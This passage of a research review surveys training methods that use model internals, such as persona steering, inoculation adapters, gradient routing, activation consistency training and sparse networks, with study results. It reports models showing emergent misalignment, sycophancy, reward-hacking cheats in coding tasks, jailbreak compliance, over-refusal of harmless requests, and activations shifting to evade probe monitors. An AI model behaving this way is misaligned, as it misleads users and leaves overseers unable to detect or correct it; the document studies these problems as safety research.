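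Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers in four domains, with 5,400 examples per domain, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were misaligned. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with steering at strength 5. Each result comes from a single run.

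| Training data | Weights | Misaligned answers to general questions, ordinary → steered | Harmful answers in the trained domain, ordinary → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 billion | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Code | 32 billion | 4.2% → under 0.1% | 56.7% → 46.3% |
| Legal | 7 billion | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Legal | 32 billion | 40.8% → 0.6% | 31.3% → 0.9% |
| Medical | 7 billion | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
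| Medical | 32 billion | 35.4% → 0.4% | 64.3% → 3.2% |
| Security | 7 billion | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |
| Security | 32 billion | 40.8% → 1.2% | 25.3% → 2.1% |

On the smaller model, steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average. It also cut the share of incoherent answers to the general questions from 11–23% to 2–6%.

The last column is harder to interpret. Kaczér and colleagues treat the harmful answers as the task the customer wanted to teach, so they count a fall as a drawback. By that measure, steering largely prevented the larger model from learning three of the four tasks. A developer who regards bad medical advice as a fault would welcome the same result, but would be disappointed that the models still learned to write insecure code. The evil vector probably accounts for much of the harm in the advice but little of the insecurity in the code. In either case, the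 developer can't choose which of these behaviours steering suppresses.

Harmless tasks give a clearer measure of capability cost, and steered models did well on them. One task was arithmetic with swapped operators, so that "+" might mean multiplication. On the three swapped versions, steered models scored between 32% and 39%, against 30% to 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. Penalizing drift from the starting model prevented almost all learning of these versions. On questions in Faroese, steering raised the average score over five runs from 40.7% to 48.9%. Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain this improvement, but suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting.

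Computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour, but the researchers preferred a method that doesn't use persona vectors. They mixed 5% ordinary safe examples into the training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94.3% on the smaller model without impairing learning in the trained domains. On the larger model it reduced general misalignment by 78% to 92%, so steering was clearly better at preventing misalignment there.

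### Side effects, and steering after training

The usual alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the finished model generates text. Chen and Arditi recommended steering during training because it better preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) tested whether a stable MMLU score was enough to show that the method was safe. They fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the strength of the vector from 0 to 3 in small steps.

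MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths for any model and trait, and the answers stayed coherent. But steering suppressed the traits much less than it had suppressed emergent misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the traits to 89–100%, and at the highest steering strength sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%. This may be partly because the highest strength was 3 rather than 5, although strengths aren't strictly comparable across vectors. The data also taught these traits directly, so the vector had to supply more than when misalignment was only a by-product.

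Refusals changed more than the traits did. After training on the hallucination data, the 14-billion-weight model complied with 91% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection without steering and 6% with full steering. Fine-tuning on those data seems to have eroded the model's refusals, and the hallucination vector may have counteracted much of that damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, it raised compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered it on another set of unsafe requests. In the 14-billion-weight model, it raised compliance on that second set from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from one run, so the small changes may be noise, but the drop from 91% to 6% is too large to ignore, and a developer who measured only MMLU, coherence and the target trait would have missed it.

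The study doesn't show whether steering after training works better. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time before steering. Subtraction brought this below 6%, with coherence above 89% in every case except hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same harmful fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues compare their reduction of about 95% with the roughly 85% that Wang and colleagues achieved by steering SAE features after training, but the models and data differed there too. A developer who steers after training must do so for every answer, but can adjust or remove the steering without training the model again.

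### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Preventative steering failed badly in its one small test in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Training alone raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at strength 1, accuracy ended at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. These figures are averages over three runs, and accuracy varied widely between them.

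The collapse probably happened because reinforcement learning has no target text. In supervised fine-tuning, a correct answer still provides a useful gradient when the vector distorts what the model would have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts with the vector on, and if it rarely solves a problem that way, training has few good attempts to reinforce. Replacing the vector with an evil prompt did no harm (91%), so asking for evil was not enough to cause the collapse. The test also had no unwanted trait to prevent, so it measured the harm from steering but not the benefit.

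So far, prompts have the better record in reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result from MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors in GRPO for a different purpose, to vary the model's attempts so that training can shape how strongly the model shows a chosen behaviour.

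On larger models, Riché and colleagues replaced the vector with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, attached it to the model while a second adapter learned the task, and then removed it. In their hardest example, they tried to teach a 70-billion-weight Llama model French from 50,000 French answers enciphered by shifting each letter, without also teaching it the cipher. Ordinary training began to teach the model both. With the inoculation adapter supplying the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although it had never seen an unenciphered French word in training. Because every training answer used the cipher, backpropagation would have counteracted an attempt to delete it from the model, and supplying it from outside avoided that conflict.

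Across the nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than preventative steering. A version that learned when to weaken the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The confidence intervals are too wide to say how large the advantage is.

These tests still fall well short of frontier training. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire acknowledged in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that their techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

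### Gradient routing

An older method lets the model learn the unwanted material but confines it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by multiplying gradients by masks that depend on the training data. A mask of 0 stops an example from updating a region of the network, and a mask of 1 allows the update. Training creates less pressure to get around the restriction because some part of the network can still learn the material.

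In their largest language experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens (words and word fragments) to a small region of a model with 0.7 billion weights, then deleted the region. They repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training and retrained the model on two examples of the deleted material. Its loss on dangerous biology texts remained 0.182 higher than before, against 0.032 on ordinary text. The biology loss also stayed high when they excluded the 20 tokens. They call this absorption, meaning that once a region specialises in a subject, the model also uses it for unlabelled text on that subject, so related knowledge collects there. The method was sensitive to its settings, and in a smaller experiment it harmed performance on the material they wanted to keep.

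In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general performance, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Reaching the same general performance took about 5% or 6% more computing, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. In tests on models with between 8 and 64 million weights, less unlabelled knowledge leaked out of the designated region as models grew. That trend is encouraging, but the largest of those models is thousands of times smaller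 than a frontier model.

### Choosing the layer, direction, strength and duration

A vector's effect depends heavily on the layer where the developer adds it. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, Tang and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. For the 14-billion-weight model they chose layers at the same relative depth without testing others, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened their results. A developer can test a layer with little compute by adding the vector there before fine-tuning and checking whether the trait appears. If it doesn't, the vector is unlikely to supply the trait during training.

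The choice of direction can go wrong in two ways. First, the vector may not represent what the model would learn from the data, in which case adding it won't lower the training loss at the first step. In most of their set-ups, Riché and colleagues saw the loss start lower with an inoculation adapter attached, which supports the idea that the adapter accounted for part of the data. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so both make useful controls. Second, the vector may represent more than its label suggests, as with the hallucination vector, which also involved refusals. A change in results on safety tests unrelated to the trait is a warning sign of this. With CAFT, a fall in the task score as soon as the deletion begins suggests that the task depends on the concept.

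No single steering strength suits every dataset. In the medical test on the 7-billion-weight model, Kaczér and colleagues cut general misalignment by 93% at strength 1.5, and the model kept almost all of what it learned in the trained domain. Strength 5 cut misalignment by 99%, but the model lost over 40% of that learning. Weaker steering isn't always safer. On the code data, 55% of answers to general questions were incoherent at strength 1, compared with 19% without steering and 3% at strength 5. Developers therefore need to try several strengths and measure general behaviour, performance on the intended task and coherence at each. In reinforcement learning, if the reward stops rising soon after steering begins, that is a reason to lower the strength or turn steering off.

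Duration covers both how long to train and how long to keep the edit in place. Training for less time is a strong baseline. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested four model families, including models as large as Qwen3-235B, and saved versions of each model throughout 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, 93% of the learning on the task came before emergent misalignment appeared. Stopping early required no access to model internals, and a developer who can stop before misalignment appears may not need an edit.

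In longer runs, a direction can go out of date, just as a fixed probe can. Goodfire considers this one of the hardest problems in the area. The developer can check by adding the original vector to a recent version of the model and seeing whether the vector still produces the trait. If it doesn't, the developer needs to compute a new one. The edit may also have to stay on during later training stages. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment returned after very little further training without a drift penalty, and nobody has shown that the effect of preventative steering lasts longer.

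A final check should use prompts that resemble the training conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with inoculation prompting, or with safe data mixed in or added afterwards, could show no misalignment on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from training. Inoculation adapters left far fewer such triggers than inoculation prompts did, perhaps because the developer removes the adapter and users can't restore it with a prompt. The same reasoning applies to steering vectors, but triggers could still come from the training data, such as a question about the same subject.

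## Putting internals into the loss, and training models to be readable

Deleting a direction or adding a steering vector changes what the model computes during training but does not change the loss function. A developer can instead add a requirement about the activations to the loss, so that backpropagation trains the model to meet it at every step. The requirement can be as narrow as a low score on one probe, but developers can also train for the much broader goal of a network whose workings people can understand.

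### The weight and the gradient

Losses of this kind share a general form:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · R(h)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_task for the ordinary training loss, h for the activations, R for any smooth function of them, and λ for how much R counts toward the total. Training settles where no small change to θ lowers the total, so if λ is 0.1, it accepts a rise of up to 0.1 in the task loss for every fall of 1 in R. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very high value lowers R but leaves the model poor at the task. The right value depends on the scales of R and L_task. A squared distance summed over several thousand activations can be thousands of times larger than a loss on predicting the next token, so even a tiny λ can have a strong effect on training.

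Suppose R is the score of a linear probe for cheating, w · h, where w is the probe's list of weights. If the score goes into the reward instead, the update for an attempt y at request x is

(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where r is the attempt's reward after the penalty and r̄ is the average reward. The probe's score enters only through r, so it can only make sampled attempts more or less likely. When the score is in the loss, backpropagation computes

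∇R = Jᵀw

where J records how much each activation changes when each weight changes. Every weight now gets its own instruction for lowering the score, even if the model has never produced a low-scoring attempt.

To see why this is risky, suppose the activation vector has length 60 and w has length 1. Moving the activations by 1 in the direction opposite to w lowers the score by 1 but changes the activations by less than 2%. Later layers can still find the information about cheating in the thousands of other directions. This shift has almost no effect on task performance, whereas a model that stops cheating loses whatever reward the cheats earned. Raising λ doesn't help, because it rewards both changes equally and the shift still sacrifices less. A function that constrains the activations as a whole leaves less room for such a shift.

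### Matching activations across prompts

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a function of this broader kind at Google DeepMind. Their starting point was that a model may answer a plain question correctly, then change its answer because of an irrelevant cue. In their example, the question is what 2 + 2 makes, option B is 5, and the cue is a claim that a maths expert usually answers B. A jailbreak similarly wraps a harmful request in text, such as a role-play, that gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.

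The model already behaves well on the clean prompt, so its behaviour there can be the training target for the wrapped prompt, with no need for a probe or labelled activations. Earlier methods that act on activations need more than this. Circuit breakers, which reroute harmful activations, need labelled data, and latent adversarial training needs a second process that keeps searching for damaging perturbations.

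Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations would help. While the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the clean prompt. The model then resisted the misleading cue 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single middle layer, it resisted 65% of the time.

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the same effect into the weights. Its loss is

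L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_θ₀,t,l(clean)‖²

where t is a position in the prompt, l is a layer, θ₀ is the model's weights before training, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. The activations are those of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The target stays fixed, so training can't close the gap by changing how the model processes the clean prompt. ACT trains on prompts only and never shows the model an answer.

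Matching activations at every position made training diverge, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the text that both prompts share at the end, which in the arithmetic example is the question. They gave the loss a weight of 10⁻⁴ and noted that even small gradients from activations can change behaviour substantially. On the small Gemma 2 model, ACT raised resistance to sycophancy from 49% to 64%, about two-fifths of the improvement from overwriting the activations.

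The comparison method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches outputs, so it requires no access to the activations. The original model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

### Results of matching activations and matching outputs

Each table cell gives three percentages: before training, after ACT and after BCT. ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, here wrapped in jailbreaks, and the WildJailbreak requests only look harmful. The first two columns of results come from models trained against sycophancy and the last two from models trained against jailbreaks.

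| Model (billions of weights) | Resisted the user's wrong answer | MMLU score | ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2) | 49 / 64 / 62 | 61.0 / 58.6 / 61.6 | 54 / 17 / 2 | 95 / 93 / 92 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 70 / 82 / 80 | 76.9 / 77.7 / 78.7 | 71 / 14 / 4 | 93 / 95 / 91 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 62 / 73 / 74 | 65.9 / 66.5 / 66.0 | 89 / 72 / 34 | 98 / 100 / 92 |
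| Gemma 3 (27) | 68 / 80 / 80 | 81.4 / 83.3 / 82.3 | 76 / 56 / 11 | 97 / 100 / 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 87 / 89 | 90.3 / 87.8 / 89.1 | 68 / 52 / 3 | 98 / 95 / 73 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy equally well. This fits the results for the four Gemma models, where both methods raised resistance to sycophancy by roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only frontier model tested, ACT's gain was within the margin of error and the model's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. BCT raised resistance by about three points and lowered MMLU by about one. Gemini already resisted 86% of the time, which left less room for either method to help.

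The source of the training answers affected capability far more than whether the training targeted activations or outputs. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3 to 66.4 when the team fine-tuned it on answers that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same purpose. ACT and BCT avoid this drop because the model generates its own training targets.

BCT was clearly better than ACT at preventing jailbreaks, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. For Gemini, the gap between the methods partly reflects which runs the team chose. For each method, they kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on a validation set, and some milder BCT runs reduced helpfulness less. They also didn't add training examples of harmless requests being answered, which is the usual remedy for excessive refusals. ACT's best result was on the larger Gemma 2 model, where it cut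 the share of attacks that succeeded from 71% to 14% without reducing answers to harmless requests. It helped much less on the newer models. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradients overwhelmed those from ACT's lightly weighted loss.

BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though the answers became more alike. ACT brought the activations together but hardly made the model more likely to produce BCT's target answers. So a developer who wants the model to process the two prompts similarly, and not just answer them similarly, can't rely on output training.

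Irpan and colleagues expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to beat BCT by a wide margin, and they report that neither happened. They consider BCT easier to use in production because it needs no extra machinery for reading activations. BCT is therefore the better default for these two problems, but ACT is worth trying where excessive refusals are the main concern.

Both methods also copy whatever the model does on the clean prompt, good or bad. Irpan and colleagues kept a jailbreak example only if the model had refused the clean request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

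### Training with most of the weights at zero

ACT constrains the activations without making them easier to understand. Training for readability aims to produce a network that people can analyze afterwards, whatever concept they are looking for. Researchers often study individual neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a single activation. In an ordinary "dense" network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and it is very hard to follow a computation through the network.

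Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of those connections. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and the team, at OpenAI, trained small ones on Python code under a strict limit:

minimise L_task(θ) subject to ‖θ‖₀ ≤ k

where ‖θ‖₀ counts the weights that aren't zero. The limit replaces the λR term, so training can't exceed it however much the task would benefit. After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the limit tightens as training proceeds. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

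To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that still performs the task when everything else is frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model was using it.

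One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quotation.

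The team used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that researchers can learn something about ordinary models by studying small sparse ones.

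The team worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The 16-fold figure compares models with equal loss, so it doesn't include this extra computing. Some of the computing is wasted because the software still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable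 and more readable, but the team struggled to preserve readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, produced a weaker effect. A developer might train a sparse model this way for one narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, and leave the frontier model's training unchanged.

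*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence to single weights, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so most of a sparse model is readable in this limited sense. The dense models in the comparison were also small, and the pretrained control had 70 million weights.

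### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which challenges the main reason for accepting such drawbacks. Researchers had long found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property they call polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated ones. Cammarata helped establish this view but now thinks researchers misread the evidence.

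The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects V shapes. Fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, and round shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata calls the underlying process recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training. A neuron in a language model might respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes him as now thinking of neurons less as nouns than as gates that control what passes through the network.

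His 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. Working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately, as "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main meaning, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are unexplained.

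The models and the units differ, so these figures don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90%. The GPT-2 XL comparison at least concerns the same network, and a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four points. It is less certain what counts as one main meaning, because a sufficiently broad description can cover almost any list of examples. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* also notes that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Cammarata himself calls the Qwen audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The technical paper that should let others check the results had not appeared when the essay came out.

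Nanda objected to the definition too. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can give a complete picture. In an example that the Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when they fire together, be part of a plan to take over the world that neither neuron's label would reveal.

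*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition. For example, two neurons have room for two concepts, but each neuron responds to both if the first concept activates both neurons equally and the second raises one while lowering the other. So even if superposition were rare, neurons might not be the right units to read. *Signal in the Noise* partly supports Cammarata. It finds that interference between seemingly unrelated concepts follows patterns that carry over from two small models to larger ones, including Llama-3.1-70B, so the mixing isn't purely random. But the researchers also used these patterns to shift the larger models' behaviour without access to their internals, which makes the interference hard to dismiss as harmless.

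If Cammarata is right, developers have much less reason to train models specifically to give each neuron a single meaning, because ordinary training already largely does this, and apparently does it better in newer models. The case for sparse weights is less affected, because sparse training mainly simplifies the connections between neurons. A dense network could have a clear label on every neuron and still combine them in ways that nobody can follow. Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the computing, however, so no frontier developer could choose it on present evidence anyway. His claim matters more for any future method that needs less computing, which would have to make models more readable than ordinary training already does.

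## Measuring what the method costs in capability

Sparse training has an obvious drawback because it needs so much extra compute. Most other methods change benchmark scores by a few points at most, and chance can produce differences of that size. A claim that a method "preserves capabilities" is therefore reliable only if the comparison behind it is sound.

### Choosing the comparison

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the loss in capability, which it calls the alignment tax, as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is easy to compute, but it understates the loss when the training also teaches the model something useful. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on programming problems while a larger language model judged each answer and triggered a penalty for suspected cheating. The trained model solved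 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training, so the formula gives no tax. But the same training on a version of the task without the loophole that allowed cheating produced a far higher score.

No single comparison answers every question a developer might have.

| Compare the method with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same data, steps and computing, without the method | The capability cost |
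| The same training on a task with its flaw repaired | How far the result falls short of sound training |
| A simulated monitor of equal accuracy whose errors are random | How much the real monitor's predictable errors add to the loss |
| The best method that uses only behaviour, at the same safety gain | Whether using internals is worthwhile |

Wong and colleagues knew which answers were cheats, so they could simulate monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and wrong at random. These monitors still penalise some honest answers, but their errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit. They matched or beat real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at improving performance. So a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much capability the model will lose when trained with it.

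*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) is a good example of a comparison with matched computing, although its method doesn't use internals. The researchers replaced 5% of the training mix with alignment data and compared the result with a baseline that used the same amount of computing. The model trained with alignment data scored higher on graduate-level science (76.2% against 71.5%) and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%). Without the matched baseline, the extra training alone could have explained both gains. For a method that uses internals, the matching should also account for the labels and any passes through a frozen copy of the model.

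Each comparison needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and the other random choices in training. Wong and colleagues used ten. On their easiest set of programming problems, the unmonitored model learned to cheat in only 60% of runs. A team that ran this baseline once would have a 40% chance of seeing no cheating and might conclude that a monitor had nothing to prevent. Three runs would all give the same result only 28% of the time. When results split, researchers should publish the result of each run, because the average doesn't describe either kind of run.

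When scores vary more smoothly, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is one point, a team needs eight runs on each side for a one-point drop to equal two standard errors. A team can afford this for a small model. Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 hours each on one H200 processor, so ten would cost under $300 at the $2.40 an hour that Goodfire paid.

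### Matching the safety gain

How much a method reduces capability depends on how strongly the developer applies it, so testing a single setting provides little information. The developer should vary the strength, plot capability against safety gain, and compare methods at the same safety gain.

Bhalla and colleagues drew such curves for four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Preference learning on a public dataset had improved the models' accuracy on a general test suite but made them comply with more harmful requests. Adding a refusal score to the reward countered this, and giving the score more weight made the models refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the accuracy gain. The capability cost is the accuracy lost relative to ordinary preference learning, even where the models still outscored the starting model. Filtering the data couldn't increase refusals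 as much, because it can only remove examples that teach compliance.

The same method did little to reduce general sycophancy in an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising the method's weight only brought sycophancy back to about its level before preference learning, which was already high, and very large weights reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little clear signal about sycophancy for the method to use. By contrast, they could make the model much more playful with only a slight loss of accuracy.

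The limit was sharper in Wong and colleagues' programming task, where penalties worth half the reward for a correct answer failed to prevent cheating. When the penalty was worth up to twice that reward and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers. A team that tested only one of these penalty strengths would have learned very little about the method.

Their medical task allows a nearly exact comparison between a probe and a method that uses only behaviour. Patients' questions suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and the flawed reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a wrong one. After the team tuned both methods, the probe cut this sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points but lowered medical performance by 1.2 points. A judge that read only the text cut sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. The capability results therefore give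 no reason to prefer the probe here, though it might still use less compute.

### Reading the Gemma benchmark table

Prasad and colleagues tested Gemma on ten benchmarks before and after training it with probe rewards. They describe the scores as similar and conclude in an appendix that the training "does not degrade general capabilities". Seven scores changed by 0.4 points or less. The larger changes were on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

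Some of each change comes from the choice of questions. If a model answers a share p₁ of n questions correctly before training and p₂ afterwards, the standard error of the change is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The appendix gives the settings for each benchmark but not the number of questions, so the calculation below assumes the standard full test sets.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before → after | Change (points) | Standard error | 95% range |
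|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 69.2 → 67.2 | −2.0 | 0.6 | −3.1 to −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 72.3 → 73.0 | +0.7 | 1.7 | −2.7 to +4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 26.3 → 27.3 | +1.0 | 4.5 | −7.7 to +9.7 |

The MMLU drop is 3.6 standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of questions. Across ten benchmarks, chance would produce at least one gap that large only about three times in a thousand. The two rises are well within sampling error. On GPQA, the score rose from 52 correct answers to 54. Guessing among the four options would get about 50 right, so the test measured almost no ability that training could have damaged.

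This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the models question by question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors shrink by about 30%. That would strengthen the evidence for the MMLU drop but still leave both rises inconclusive. Averaging each model's scores over several answers to every question also reduces the standard error. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4% without averaging and 1–2% with it.

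The drop in the MMLU score still might not be a loss of knowledge. The software picked out each answer by matching patterns in the model's text, and a model that has learned to qualify its claims may phrase answers in ways the patterns miss. Having a careful reader regrade the same text would settle this. The table also doesn't show that the probes caused the drop. It has no scores for the supervised baseline or for a model trained with similar reinforcement learning but a different reward. It gives only one score per benchmark for the trained policy and doesn't show how much the three training runs differed.

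The mathematics result is even less informative. Google's published score for the original Gemma on MATH, a set of competition problems, is 83.8, but Prasad and colleagues measured 23.3. They suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring may explain such gaps. If the evaluation software misses correct answers at random, it counts only 28% of the problems the model solves, and a real loss of five points would appear as a loss of 1.4. Even on the full set of 5,000 problems, that is less than two standard errors. The measured change of −0.3 is therefore compatible with a substantial loss in hard reasoning.

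"Similar" fairly describes most of the table, but the conclusion that training did no damage is too strong. To support that claim, a team should decide before testing how large a loss it would accept, then check whether the 95% range rules out a larger one. With a limit of one point, the results on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA all fail this check. A test with scores like GPQA's would need about 15,600 questions for two standard errors to equal one point.

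### What short benchmarks miss

A small drop on one benchmark can accompany a large drop on another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied an alignment method unrelated to interpretability at greater strength to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, about as much as in the Gemma experiment, but its GSM8K score fell by 16.7. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU rose slightly and GSM8K fell by 2.3. Gemma's GSM8K result rules out a drop as large as Qwen's on easy math problems, but provides little evidence about harder ones.

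Long tasks magnify small losses in capability. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, must get 200 steps right to finish a task. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the agent finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.3% per step, it finishes only 25%. No ordinary benchmark would detect a 0.2-point change, and this calculation ignores that real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, so the only reliable check is to run long tasks.

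Multiple-choice tests also don't measure calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for the Gemma policy because the policy learned to disown true claims as well as false ones. Prasad and colleagues checked the calibration of their probes, but the policy's expressions of doubt need the same check.

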